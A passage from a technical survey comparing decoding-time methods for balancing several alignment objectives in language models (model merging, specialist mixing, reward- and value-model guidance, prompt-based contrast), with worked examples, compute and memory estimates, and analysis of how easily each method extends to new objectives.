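| Exponentiated value | After P | After Q | Probability of P |
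|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | (9 + 1)/2 = 5 | 4 | 5/9 |
| Harmlessness alone | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 | 4 | 5/9 |
| Separate values added (mixing and value guidance) | 5 | 4 | 5/9 |
| Exact value of the equal mixture | (3 + 3)/2 = 3 | 4 | 3/7 |

After P, the helpful specialist writes A nine times in ten and the harmless one writes B nine times in ten. Their overlap is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, and 5 × 0.6 gives the correct 3. The error affects only the first token, because the second token completes the reply and its value is the reward.

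Here both routes move the probability of P in the wrong direction. The reference gives P a probability of 0.50, and the optimum lowers it to 0.43, but both routes raise it to 0.56. Their policy is worth 1.22 after the KL penalty, compared with 1.24 for the reference and 1.25 for the optimum. The loss is small when the system samples its tokens, but greedy decoding, which MOD uses, would always choose P and never write C, the reply with the highest weighted reward. Stronger alignment increases the error. At β = 0.5, both routes give P a probability of 0.72 instead of the exact 0.36.

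*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) bounded this overestimate by how far the two policies diverge at later steps. Combining policies therefore works well if they agree, or if the choices that matter for one objective make little difference to the other. In one experiment, one robot policy stacked Lego blocks and another avoided an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and succeeded in three of ten trials, while the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The combined policy succeeded in all ten. These objectives were compatible because a path around the obstacle still ends at the blocks. Humour and factual accuracy may often be compatible too, but fully answering a dangerous question is incompatible with refusing to answer it.

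*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the sum of values is exact when one step remains and that the error grows with the number of steps. In text, the opening words are therefore the most prone to error. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) derives the exact correction for any weighting of two rewards from the divergence between the policies at later steps. The correction changes with the weighting, so a language model provider would need to estimate it for every unfinished text and every preference vector.

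*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* reports a small test with GPT-2. To find physicists who are also authors, the researchers multiplied the model's predictions after the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They scored 200 completions in two ways, by combining the predictions token by token and by multiplying the probabilities of whole completions, and compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090, not distinguishable from zero. Token-by-token mixing gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. The test used one old model and one pair of prompts, and the completions came from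 a search that used the token-by-token scores. Specialists tuned from one reference under a KL penalty should overlap more, so the error from mixing them token by token may be much smaller.

The paper's remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, weights drafts by the overlap that ordinary mixing discards. In the P and Q example, 5/9 of the drafts begin with P. When the system extends them, the products of the specialists' probabilities add up to 0.6, so it multiplies the weight of those drafts by 0.6. Drafts that begin with Q keep their full weight. The total weights for P and Q are then in the ratio 3 to 4, as the exact solution requires. The same correction would work for value guidance, since it has the same next-token probabilities. With a limited number of drafts, the result is approximate.

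### What still differs

ARM guidance does not match the other two, even with perfect training. The table shows the probability of P in the same example for a user who wants only helpfulness and for one who wants an equal balance.

| Perfectly trained version | Helpfulness only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| MOD, or guidance by best values | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Guidance by averages over the frozen model's replies | 0.43 | 0.43 |
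| ARM guidance | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With all the weight on one objective, MOD runs that objective's specialist. This holds for trained models too, so any fault at that setting comes from training, not mixing. A perfect ARM gives P a probability of 10/14 because it sums the exponentiated rewards of A and B instead of averaging them, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. The decoding rule omits a normaliser for each opening, which is the probability that the frozen model and the guide, running independently, would finish the reply the same way. The normaliser is 0.5 after P and 1 after Q, and including it restores the correct 5/9.

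The weak-to-strong variant of MOD makes a milder version of this error, because its small models account for how the small untuned model would continue the text, not how the large one would. If the small untuned model wrote A after P 80% of the time, the variant would give P a probability of 0.65 for a user who wanted only helpfulness. The error disappears if the two untuned models continue the text in the same way.

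Guidance by plain averages, as in the FUDGE loss, errs in the opposite direction from mixing. The averages are exact for equal weights here, though, because A and B have the same weighted reward. A value model retrained for only a few rounds may fall between the plain averages and the best values, and could be closer to the exact value of a mixture than a perfect value model would be.

Trained systems also differ because they learn different things from different data. A specialist must store the whole next-token distribution, while a value model only has to predict a score, which is why Carleton and colleagues could use a much smaller network for it. Shi and colleagues trained some specialists with PPO on replies the specialists wrote themselves, and others with DPO on preference pairs. Value models instead learn from scored replies by the frozen or guided model. Two systems that would be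 identical with perfect training can therefore make different mistakes on the same prompt, and a difference in their measured rewards reflects training more than the decoding formula.

The top-k limit in MAVIS can also make it differ from mixing. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under the frozen model, but its value is 5β higher than every alternative's. The full formula would raise its probability to 0.13, as would MOD with perfect specialists. If the token is outside the top k, MAVIS never generates it. The limit also guards against a value model that gives a nonsensical token a high score.

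A provider can change the strength of guidance for each request by changing β in the decoding rule. With MOD, this is possible only if the reference model also runs, as in DeRa, and the two routes are then the same computation. The adjustment is approximate in both cases because the best values depend on β. For a user who wants only helpfulness, doubling the strength gives P a probability of 0.61 by either route, while specialists or values trained at half the original β would give 0.72.

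## Compute and memory

One system can need several times as much compute as another that produces the same next-token probabilities, depending on how many models process each token and how large those models are. Suppose there are k objectives (M in the earlier formulas), the base model has N parameters and each guide has n. A model uses almost every parameter in one multiplication and one addition for each token it processes, so the total number of parameters in the running models is a good first measure of the work per token.

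### Counting the models

Lin and colleagues list how many models each method trains and runs. The table gives these counts in parameters and also includes value models that score K candidate tokens at each step.

| Method | Trains | Runs | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | k of size N | 1 of size N | N |
| Mixing (MOD) | k of size N | k of size N | kN |
| Weak-to-strong MOD | k of size n | 1 of size N, k + 1 of size n | N + (k + 1)n |
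| Separate ARMs | k of size n | 1 of size N, k of size n | N + kn |
| One conditioned ARM (PARM) | 1 of size n | 1 of size N, 1 of size n | N + n |
| Separate value models | k of size n | 1 of size N, k of size n | N + kKn |

For weak-to-strong MOD, Lin and colleagues leave out the untuned small model, which also has to run.

Merging is always the cheapest to run, because a guide adds work to a base model that has to run anyway. Guidance can still cost less than mixing. Separate ARMs do so when N + kn < kN, which rearranges to

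n < N(k − 1)/k

To use fewer resources than mixing, each guide must be less than half the size of the base model for two objectives, less than two thirds for three, and less than nine tenths for ten. A single conditioned guide only has to satisfy n < (k − 1)N, where n is the guide's size, N is the base's size and k is the number of objectives. With two objectives, it ties with mixing when it is as large as the base and uses fewer resources when it is smaller. Weak-to-strong MOD has the stricter limit n < N(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is a third of the base for two objectives and half for three.

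Lin and colleagues' experiments include three combinations of model sizes. The first two use Alpaca, with 7-billion-parameter (7B) guides steering either a 7B or a 65B base. In the third, 1.1B TinyLlama guides steer the 7B chat version of Llama 2 on three objectives. The work per token, in billions of parameters, is as follows.

| Method | k = 2, 7B guides, 7B base | k = 2, 7B guides, 65B base | k = 3, 1.1B guides, 7B base |
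|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 7 | 65 | 7 |
| Mixing | 14 | 130 | 21 |
| Weak-to-strong MOD | – | 86 | 11.4 |
| Separate ARMs | 21 | 79 | 10.3 |
| One conditioned ARM | 14 | 72 | 8.1 |

In the first case, separate ARMs need 1.5 times as much computation as mixing and three times as much as merging. When the guides are as large as the base, k guides always need one more pass than k specialists because the base must also run. If separate ARMs score higher than merging at these sizes, they therefore do so with 21 billion parameters, while merging uses 7 billion.

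Guiding takes less compute than mixing with the 65B base, where separate ARMs need 61% as much as mixing and one conditioned ARM needs 55%. Compared with merging, separate ARMs need 22% more compute and one conditioned ARM needs 11% more. With three small guides on a 7B base, separate ARMs need about half as much compute as mixing.

### Why one guide was not three times faster

Lin and colleagues claim that replacing k guides with one makes inference k times faster. They also timed the third combination as it generated 512 tokens on one Nvidia A40 GPU. The table compares the measured times with the parameter count.

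| Method | Small models running | Predicted work relative to PARM | Measured time (s) | Measured time relative to PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARM | 1 | 1 | 38.96 | 1 |
| Separate ARMs (GenARM) | 3 | 1.27 | 48.39 | 1.24 |
| Weak-to-strong MOD | 4 | 1.41 | 58.98 | 1.51 |

With three objectives, PARM was 1.24 times as fast as separate ARMs, close to the 1.27 expected from the count. The two additional guides that separate ARMs require took 9.43 seconds, or about 4.7 seconds each. Subtracting one guide's time from PARM's total leaves about 34.2 seconds for the base model, which both systems have to run. PARM therefore cut the time spent on guides threefold, from about 14.1 seconds to 4.7, but the base model took most of the time in both systems.

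At the same speeds, ten objectives would take about 81 seconds with separate guides and 39 with one, a ratio of 2.1. If every guide were as large as the base model, the ratio for k objectives would be (k + 1)/2, or 2 for three objectives. The ratio approaches k only when the guides are much larger than the model they steer, which would remove the main reason for using a guide.

Weak-to-strong MOD took 10.6 seconds longer than the separate ARMs. One more small model should account for about 4.7 seconds of the difference, and the rest probably comes from the implementation.

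Implementation matters even more when timings come from different papers. Xu and colleagues ran a 7B base with a 7B guide on a different GPU, an RTX A6000, and needed about 57 milliseconds per token. PARM needed 76 milliseconds on the A40, although its two models total 8.1 billion parameters rather than 14 billion. These timings are useful only for comparing methods within one paper.

### Scoring candidates and looking ahead

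Judged by parameter count, value models seem to need far more compute than mixing. MAVIS, for example, scores 40 candidates for every token. With a 7B base model and two value models of 1.1 billion parameters each, that comes to 7 + 2 × 40 × 1.1 = 95 billion parameters per token, compared with 14 billion for mixing two 7B models. To use fewer than mixing, each value model would need fewer than N(k − 1)/(kK) parameters, where N is the size of the base model, k is the number of value models (and of models mixed), and K is the number of candidates. Here that limit is about 88 million.

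The user's waiting time need not grow in proportion to this work, because a GPU generating a single reply spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Once it has fetched them, it can apply them to 40 candidates almost as quickly as to one.

Xu and colleagues timed the generation of 128 tokens with a 7B base model and a 7B reward model, for a single objective. ARGS scored ten candidates per token, so its work per token was 7 + 10 × 7 = 77 billion parameters. That is 5.5 times the 14 billion for an ARM, but ARGS took only 6% longer.

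| Method | What happens before each choice | Time for 128 tokens (s) |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | One pass through the guide scores the whole vocabulary | 7.28 |
| ARGS | The reward model scores ten candidate tokens | 7.74 |
| CARDS | The base writes several short segments and the reward model helps select one | 87.09 |
| Transfer-Q | The base extends ten candidates by 20 tokens each, and the reward model scores them | 130.53 |

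The waiting time for a single reply with value guidance should therefore be closer to an estimate based on N + kn parameters (9.2 billion in the MAVIS example) than to one based on 95 billion.

Looking ahead slows generation even when candidates run in parallel. Transfer-Q has the base model generate about 200 extra tokens for every token it keeps, in ten continuations of 20 tokens each. The continuations can run in parallel, but the tokens within each must be generated one after another. Transfer-Q took 18 times as long as GenARM, a slowdown much closer to 20 than to 200.

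Another alternative is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Xu and colleagues used 16 replies, which means 16 times the base model's work. With enough hardware, the replies could run in parallel, so the user would not have to wait 16 times as long.

Consulting the value model less often or scoring fewer candidates could reduce the compute that value guidance needs. Carleton and colleagues note that many earlier methods consult the value model only between chunks of text instead of at every token. In their tests, scoring fewer candidates sometimes also raised the reward, but with a significant increase in KL divergence from the base model.

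They also distilled three value models into a single network with three outputs, trained to reproduce the original models' scores. This reduces the work per token from N + kKn to N + Kn, or from 139 to 51 billion parameters with 40 candidates and a 7B base. Distillation makes the values less accurate, but the distilled model still earned a higher weighted reward than rewarded soups at five of the six tested weightings of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

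### Memory for weights and conversations

At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a 7B model occupies 14 GB and a 65B model 130 GB. Mixing fully trained specialists requires memory for all of them. Shi and colleagues tested a combination of a 7B coding model and two 13B models, which needs about 66 GB. They acknowledge this memory requirement and suggest either storing the specialists as low-rank adapters on a shared base or spreading the models over several machines.

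Adapters remove nearly all the extra memory for weights. In a 7B Llama model, a rank-8 adapter on the query, key and value matrices has about 6.3 million parameters and takes 13 MB, so two specialists add about 25 MB to the 14 GB base. Compute remains kN, because every token still has to go through the whole network once for each specialist.

The same arithmetic reduces the importance of PARM's compact adapter. For a weight matrix with p rows and q columns, it has

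(p + q)(r_1 + r_2) + r_1² + k r_2²

parameters, where r_1 and r_2 are the ranks of its shared and preference-dependent parts. With p = q = 4,096 and both ranks equal to 4, that is 65,536 plus 16 plus 16 for each objective. A third objective therefore adds 16 parameters per matrix, whereas a third ordinary adapter would add 65,536.

In Lin and colleagues' three-objective experiment, PARM had 1.53 million trainable parameters and the three separate guides had 4.59 million in total. That is a threefold difference, but it amounts to only about 6 MB, while the TinyLlama model that carries the adapters takes up 2.2 GB. PARM saves substantial memory only if each separate guide would otherwise be stored as a complete model.

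Conversations also take up memory. A running model stores a key vector and a value vector from each attention layer for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with the text, and each conversation needs its own. Specialists built on the same base model cannot share a cache, because their adapters change the vectors.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 2,000 tokens |
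|---|---|---|
| Llama, 65B | 2.6 MB | 5.2 GB |
| Llama, 7B | 0.5 MB | 1.0 GB |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.02 MB | 0.05 GB |

TinyLlama's cache is especially small because groups of its attention heads share keys and values, an arrangement that many newer models also use.

With a 65B base and two objectives, mixing two adapters takes about 130 GB for weights and 10.5 GB for each 2,000-token conversation. Guidance by two 7B ARMs takes about 144 GB for weights, if the guides are adapters on one 7B model, and 7.3 GB per conversation. Guidance therefore needs less total memory only when five or more such conversations run at once.

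Value models can add many short-lived cache entries, one set for each candidate. Carleton and colleagues adopt a technique that appends all the candidates to one sequence and changes the attention mask so that tokens in one candidate can't draw on tokens in another. This lets the value model score all the candidates using one copy of the conversation's cache. Carleton and colleagues use it when they generate several replies together, since they saw no speed-up for single replies.

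### Serving users with different preferences

A busy provider generates replies for many users in one batch, and the GPU applies each weight it fetches to every conversation in that batch. This favours methods that use the same weights for every user.

Mixing and separate guides can serve users with different preferences in the same batch, because the system applies the preference vector only when it combines the models' outputs. One user can ask for a preference vector of (0.9, 0.1) and the next for (0.2, 0.8). A merged model, however, has different weights for each preference vector. Carleton and colleagues count this as a notable disadvantage of rewarded soups, which they say can process a batch only if all its users want the same balance.

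A provider could prepare a merged model for each of a fixed set of balances between objectives. At intervals of 0.1, two objectives require 11 models, or 154 GB for a 7B base, and three require 66 models, or 924 GB. Dividing users among these models also makes each batch smaller. The alternative is to merge afresh for each query, but Gupta and colleagues argue that this becomes compute-intensive as the number of objectives and the precision of the weights increase, even with low-rank adapters.

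For full models the objection is sound. The merge itself takes only about as much arithmetic as generating k tokens, but the result is another 14 GB of weights that no other user may need. For adapters, though, there is a way round it. A layer with input h can compute

W_0h + λ_1B_1(A_1h) + … + λ_kB_k(A_kh)

without ever forming the merged matrix. The result is exactly the same as merging the adapters' products, and W_0, the A matrices and the B matrices are the same for all users. Only the coefficients λ_i differ. For two rank-8 adapters on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the extra work is 0.8%. With the rank-64 adapters that Carleton and colleagues used for their 7B specialists, it would be about 6%. The extra work grows with the number of objectives but not with the precision of the weights. The serving software has to support separate coefficients for each user, and many small matrix products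 run less efficiently than a few large ones, so the actual slowdown could exceed these percentages.

The weights of PARM's guide also change with the preference vector, and the same method works for it. Users can share the thin matrices, and each user needs only their own four-by-four matrix for every adapted weight matrix.

Batching can also help when several adapters serve a single user. If two specialists are adapters on one base, the system can batch them and fetch the base weights once for both. Mixing would then take much less than twice as long as merging when the GPU is otherwise idle. Three ARMs on one TinyLlama could run together in the same way, which would remove much of PARM's lead in speed. Carleton and colleagues mention that mixing with MOD could approach the speed of rewarded soups if each specialist had its own GPU, or its own part of one. This would shorten the user's wait,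 but the provider would still pay for the same amount of work.

These savings shrink under heavy load. Once a batch is large enough, arithmetic takes longer than fetching weights, and the parameter count becomes a better guide to GPU time. Mixing two specialists then takes about twice as much GPU time per reply as running a merged model. Value guidance slows down the most, because the 40 candidates that add little time for a lone user now compete with other users' tokens for computation. Judged by parameter count, the MAVIS example needs almost seven times as much computation as mixing.

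A model that takes the preference vector in its prompt avoids most of this extra compute and memory. Gupta and colleagues' version uses the same weights for every user, so its work per token is N and it can serve any combination of users in a batch. Choosing one of the three routes makes sense only if its benefits over this alternative, and over the other two routes, justify its extra compute, memory or complexity.

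### The cost of training

Merging and mixing can use the same k specialists, so they need the same training compute. Guidance needs less, mainly because its guides can be smaller than the base. Training an ARM takes about as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size. On the same data, Xu and colleagues trained a 7B ARM in 12,162 seconds and a 7B reward model in 11,722 seconds, a difference of 4%. The ARM has about 2% more parameters because its last layer scores the whole vocabulary instead of producing one number.

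A DPO specialist of the same size should take slightly more compute to train than an ARM, since its loss also needs the reference model's probabilities. Specialists trained with PPO take more compute because PPO generates replies throughout training and needs a reward model to score them.

Training PARM's single guide for one pass through all the data takes about as much work as training k separate guides for one pass each, because PARM computes a loss for each objective at every step. In the two-objective experiment with Alpaca, Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two epochs and each separate ARM for one, so PARM received about twice as much training as the separate ARMs combined, if an epoch covers every objective's data. In the three-objective experiment, they trained both methods for one epoch.

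Gupta and colleagues matched the total number of training epochs by training their prompt-conditioned model for two epochs and each of the two rewarded-soups specialists for one.

Value models are small, but collecting their training data can take a lot of compute. Carleton and colleagues compared the GPU time that MAVIS and PPO needed to align the 13B version of Llama 2 for summary quality and factual accuracy. Training the two PPO specialists took just under 17 GPU hours. Collecting data for two TinyLlama value models and training them took about 19.3 GPU hours on the same machine, roughly 14% more, although the value models are about a twelfth the size of the model that PPO trained.

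Most of the value models' training data comes from the large model. With the usual settings, a tree of replies starts with four continuations of a prompt and splits in two at each of four later levels, so it can end in 64 finished replies. Later rounds start with two continuations and can produce 32. Because replies on the same branch share their opening, a tree requires about 40% of the tokens that 64 independent replies would. Later rounds are slower per token because the value model guides the generation.

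The summarisation task was a favourable case for MAVIS. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, and the quality model needed one round of training and the accuracy model two. If the two objectives shared their first-round replies, as the method allows, the training data came from about 6,200 trees. For helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with the same 13B model, replies could have up to 128 tokens and the value models needed three or four rounds. That makes about 39,000 trees if the objectives again shared their first-round replies. PPO would also need more compute on that task because replies are longer and it trains three specialists instead of two, but the number of trees rises sixfold. MAVIS's extra compute is therefore probably well above 14% there.

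Generating trees is easy to divide among many machines, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total GPU hours. Carleton and colleagues recommend collecting plenty of data in the first round, when generation is fastest. They acknowledge that their training procedure is more complex than fine-tuning one model per objective and may be slower.

Training happens once, while a guide adds work to every token that users receive. A provider able to train the large model can estimate when guidance stops saving compute compared with merging. Full training on a token takes roughly three times as much work as running the model on it, because the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. If each objective has T tokens of training data, training k guides instead of k specialists saves about 3kT(N − n). Running the guides adds kn for every token generated. The saving is used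 up after

3T(N − n)/n

tokens. For 7B guides and a 65B base, this is about 25T. Suppose each objective has 8,000 pairs of replies, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, and that each pair contains 300 tokens with its prompt. T is then 2.4 million, and the saving lasts for about 60 million generated tokens, or 120,000 replies of 500 tokens each. With adapters it runs out sooner, since training them takes less work. Compared with mixing, guidance in this configuration costs less both to train and to run, so there is no such limit.

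Developers who cannot afford to train the large model can also reduce the memory needed to run it by quantising it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Xu and colleagues used a quantised 65B model. A frozen 65B model takes up about 33 GB at four bits per weight, compared with 130 GB at 16 bits.

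## Adding or changing an objective

A provider that changes its objectives or its base model has to train something again, and the routes differ in how much of the earlier work it can reuse. Suppose a provider serves a chat model with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. It adds humour, later drops an objective, then moves to a new base model, and finally lets users describe an objective in their own words. The table covers adding humour and replacing the base model. N is the size of the base model, and n is the size of a small model or guide.

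| Route | Adding humour | Replacing the base model | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Train one specialist of size N | Retrain every specialist | Architecture and starting point |
| Mixing (MOD) | Train one specialist of size N | Retrain every specialist | Tokenizer |
| Weak-to-strong MOD | Train one specialist of size n | Keep the small models | Tokenizer |
| Separate ARMs | Train one guide of size n | Keep the guides | Tokenizer |
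| Separate value models | Train one guide of size n on the base model's replies | Retrain every guide | The base model itself |
| One conditioned ARM (PARM) | Retrain the guide on all three objectives | Keep the guide | Tokenizer |

### One objective more, one objective fewer

With merging, mixing or separate guides, adding an objective such as humour requires one new model and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Carleton and colleagues present quick addition of objectives as an advantage of their separate value models, but merging has the same advantage. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) rate merged specialists as extensible and a single model that is given preferences in its prompt as not extensible.

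The matching requirements limit where the new model can come from. A humour specialist for merging must start from the same checkpoint as the other two, so the provider must have kept that checkpoint and cannot use somebody else's model. Mixing runs with any downloaded humour model that shares the tokenizer, although the exact formula also requires the same reference model and β. An ARM scores every entry in the base model's vocabulary, so it needs that model's tokenizer unless the provider converts all predictions to bytes. A value model also requires a reward model for humour and scored replies.

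PARM's guide has to be retrained when an objective is added, because Lin and colleagues train a single guide on all the objectives together. The provider could try training only the 1,536 parameters that a third objective, humour, adds to the 7B guide and freezing the rest, which would leave replies unchanged for users who want no humour. But the frozen thin matrices hold only directions learned for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the new parameters may not be enough to produce humour from those directions. Full retraining needs the old preference data as well as the new. With separate guides, a provider that grows from two objectives to five, one at a time, trains three new guides on one dataset each. With PARM, it retrains on three datasets, then four, then five, which makes twelve passes over a dataset instead of three.

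Dropping an objective is easy with every approach, since the provider can set its weight to zero and rescale the others. But if the provider drops humour because its labels were faulty, deleting a separate humour model removes their influence completely. PARM's shared matrices would retain that influence until they were retrained.

### A new base model

Merged and mixed specialists are modified copies of the old base model, so the provider must retrain them all to benefit from a better one. ARMs can carry over to a new base model, as Lin and colleagues showed by using one 7B PARM with both Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-65B. Both bases belong to one family, so this result is only weak evidence that ARMs carry over to a different family. Value models are tied to one base model, so the provider should expect to retrain them too.

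Guidance needs as many new models per objective as merging or mixing does, so the common claim that it is the easiest method to extend is only partly right. It saves work because a guide can be much smaller than the base model and because some guides still work when the base model is replaced. Weak-to-strong MOD shares both advantages. Value models can also be small, but they can't be reused with a new base. A guide as large as the base saves work only if it can be reused.

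### The argument for joint training

Lin and colleagues accept retraining to avoid the conflicts they expect between separately trained guides. PARM had a higher average weighted reward than separate ARMs in each of their tests. It scored 3.46 against 1.81 with the 65B base, and 1.42 against 0.93 with three objectives and a different base. PARM's results were also more evenly spaced along the front, while those of the separate ARMs clustered in some parts and left gaps in others.

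A difference in scale would produce the same pattern. If the helpfulness scores vary ten times as much as the harmlessness scores, a helpfulness weight of w gives helpfulness a share of 10w/(10w + 1 − w) in the combined score. That share is zero when w is 0, but 53% when w is 0.1 and 91% when w is 0.5, so ten of the eleven usual settings favour helpfulness. Rescaling the scores of separate guides would test this explanation with far less compute than training them jointly.

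Carleton and colleagues' comparison with PARM suggests that separate training can work. Value models differ from ARMs in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training, but it makes it less likely that conflict is unavoidable.

### Why old weights change their meaning

Adding an objective changes the effect of the old weights even if the old models stay the same. One cause is that the weights must sum to one. If a user moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to add humour, the pull towards helpfulness and harmlessness falls by a fifth. Restoring that pull while keeping the new ratio requires (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), which sums to 1.25. Guidance can use these weights directly, because the base model enters the formula separately. Mixing can use them only if the reference model also runs, with a power of −0.25. Merging would have to extrapolate beyond its specialists,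 where the evidence that averaging parameters works no longer applies.

The other cause is the scale of the rewards. *Swiss-Knife* notes that DPO training does not fix the scale or offset of a model's learned reward. In theory, the share of judges who prefer one reply to another would determine the scale, but briefly trained adapters can stop at different distances from that theoretical value. The paper proves that, without a correction, an objective's influence on the ranking of candidates is proportional to its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores.

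In the paper's system, the median standard deviations were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Equal weights therefore gave the three objectives about 52%, 39% and 9% of the influence. A user who wanted them to count equally would have had to request roughly 11% harmlessness, 16% helpfulness and 73% honesty. A new objective can also outweigh the others. If humour had replaced honesty with a standard deviation of 0.05, equal weights would have given it 85% of the influence.

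### Normalising within a batch of candidates

*Swiss-Knife* corrects the scales while the reply is being written. A 3B drafting model proposes seven candidates for the next step. Each objective has a DPO-trained adapter on a frozen 7B model, and the adapter's score r_i(c) for candidate c is β times the average log-ratio, per token, between the adapted and the frozen model's probabilities. For each objective, the system subtracts the mean of the seven scores and divides by their standard deviation:

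r̂_i(c) = (r_i(c) − mean_i) / (sd_i + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The preference vector then weights the normalised scores. Multiplying all of one adapter's rewards by ten, or adding a constant to them, no longer affects the ranking. Finally the system compares candidates in pairs, taking the drafting model's own probabilities into account, and samples one of the better candidates. Normalisation doesn't make any new trade-off reachable, as the paper acknowledges. It changes which weights lead to which trade-off.

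Dividing each objective's scores by their standard deviation also discards information about how much the candidates differ on that objective. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and all seven candidates are harmless. Their harmlessness scores differ only by noise, but dividing by the small standard deviation makes that noise count as much as a real difference in helpfulness.

To test the correction, the researchers switched it off for 60 prompts at seven weightings. A combined score for quality, safety and honesty fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell most and safety hardly changed, as expected from the unequal standard deviations. But the researchers had also removed the normalisation that keeps the tournament from overwhelming the adapters' scores. Without it, the tournament term was typically 524 times as large as the adapters' term, so the test cannot show how much of the drop came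 from unequal scales between objectives.

Normalisation did not give users much control either. The rank correlation between an objective's requested weight and its measured score was only 0.21, which is not statistically significant with seven weightings. Quality was 0.799 whether all the weight was on helpfulness or on harmlessness. Honesty scored 0.649 when it had all the weight, but 0.687 and 0.694 when it shared the weight equally with one of the other objectives. Giving objectives equal influence on each choice between candidates evidently does not guarantee a visible effect on the finished reply.

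The paper also reports that swapping one adapter for another takes 0.05 milliseconds. This applies only to existing adapters; a new objective still needs DPO training. Generation is slow, at 2.13 tokens per second with three objectives and 4.83 with one, compared with 24.5 for the frozen model alone.

### Checking the new combinations

A modular system saves training, but the provider still has to test how the new model combines with the old ones. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts for three objectives. With that many prompts, testing every weighting in steps of 0.1 means generating and scoring 11,000 replies for two objectives (11 weightings), 66,000 for three (66 weightings) and 286,000 for four (286 weightings).

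Using separate models reduces this testing only slightly. The system behaves as it did before when the humour weight is zero, so adding the third objective leaves 55 of the 66 weightings to test. Retraining PARM means testing all 66. A new base model requires repeating every test, whichever method is used.

Researchers usually test a sample of the possible weightings. Lin and colleagues tested 36 weightings of three objectives. These included all 30 on the grid that give at least one objective no weight, but only 6 of the grid's 36 that give weight to all three. *Swiss-Knife* used seven weightings, only one of which gave weight to all three. These studies therefore tested few of the weightings where conflicts between three objectives would appear, and a customer who asks for all three will need one of those weightings.

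### Contrasting prompts

None of the methods that require training can immediately meet an objective that a user has just typed in. The provider could have a language model label pairs of replies according to the user's description and then train a specialist or a guide on them, but the user would have to wait. Prompting avoids this training because the base model may already be able to write funny or brief replies when asked.

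For each objective, Fu and colleagues' multi-objective contrastive alignment (MCA) uses an expert prompt to elicit the desired quality and an adversarial prompt to elicit its opposite. To write these prompts, the system collects four replies to a question and scores them with a reward model. It then shows a language model the better half as examples for writing still better replies, and the worse half as examples for writing worse ones. After three rounds, it gives another model the best and worst replies to two questions and has it write an instruction that would produce the difference.

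During generation, the frozen model predicts the next token s under every prompt, and the system combines the predictions as

π(s) ∝ w_1 π(s|z_1⁺)/π(s|z_1⁻) + … + w_M π(s|z_M⁺)/π(s|z_M⁻)

where z_i⁺ and z_i⁻ are the expert and adversarial prompts for objective i. It considers only tokens with more than a tenth of the top token's probability under the expert prompt, which keeps out unlikely tokens with extreme ratios.

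This formula averages ratios, whereas the exact solution averages their logarithms. Suppose one token has a ratio of 10 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and another has a ratio of 2 for both. At equal weights, MCA scores them 5.05 and 2 and ranks the first higher. The averaged logarithms are 0 and 0.69, so the exact solution ranks the second higher, as a compromise between the two objectives.

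Fu and colleagues first tested MCA on one objective at a time. The table shows average rewards on the HH-RLHF dialogues for two untuned models, the same models with MCA, and versions fine-tuned with PPO for each objective.

| Model and objective | Untuned | With MCA | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, helpfulness | 1.43 | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Phi-2, harmlessness | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B, helpfulness | 0.47 | 1.03 | 2.68 |
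| Llama-2-7B, harmlessness | −0.17 | −0.03 | 2.77 |

On Phi-2, prompting did about as well as training. On Llama-2-7B, prompting achieved a quarter of PPO's gain in helpfulness and a twentieth of its gain in harmlessness. Changing the weights on two objectives traded one average reward against the other, but a high reward did not always mean a good reply. For example, with 90% of the weight on harmlessness, one reply to a question about hurting someone with an ice pick was just "Hi there."

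MCA is less extensible than its lack of training suggests. It assumes a reward model for every objective, and a user's one-line description does not provide one. A simpler version that only inserted the objective's name into the prompt did worse. For HH-RLHF, the researchers wrote one adversarial prompt for all three objectives, asking for unhelpful, harmful and monotonous replies. Extending that prompt to a fourth objective would change the contrast for the first three. They tested no more than three objectives, on models of at most 7 billion parameters.

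### Rewards from the base model itself

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, need only the description. Their method runs the base model with and without a prompt c_k that describes objective k, and defines the reward of the next token s as

R̂_k(s) = β log( π_base(s|x, y_<t, c_k) / π_base(s|x, y_<t) )

This is the formula that recovers a reward from an aligned model and its reference, but with the prompted base model in place of the aligned one. Weighting these rewards amounts to MOD with prompted copies of the base model as its specialists. MATO multiplies the specialists' combined prediction by the base model's prediction under a prompt that lists all the objectives and weights. It then makes 80 small updates to the result, moving it further from the unprompted model while a penalty keeps it close to the combined prediction.

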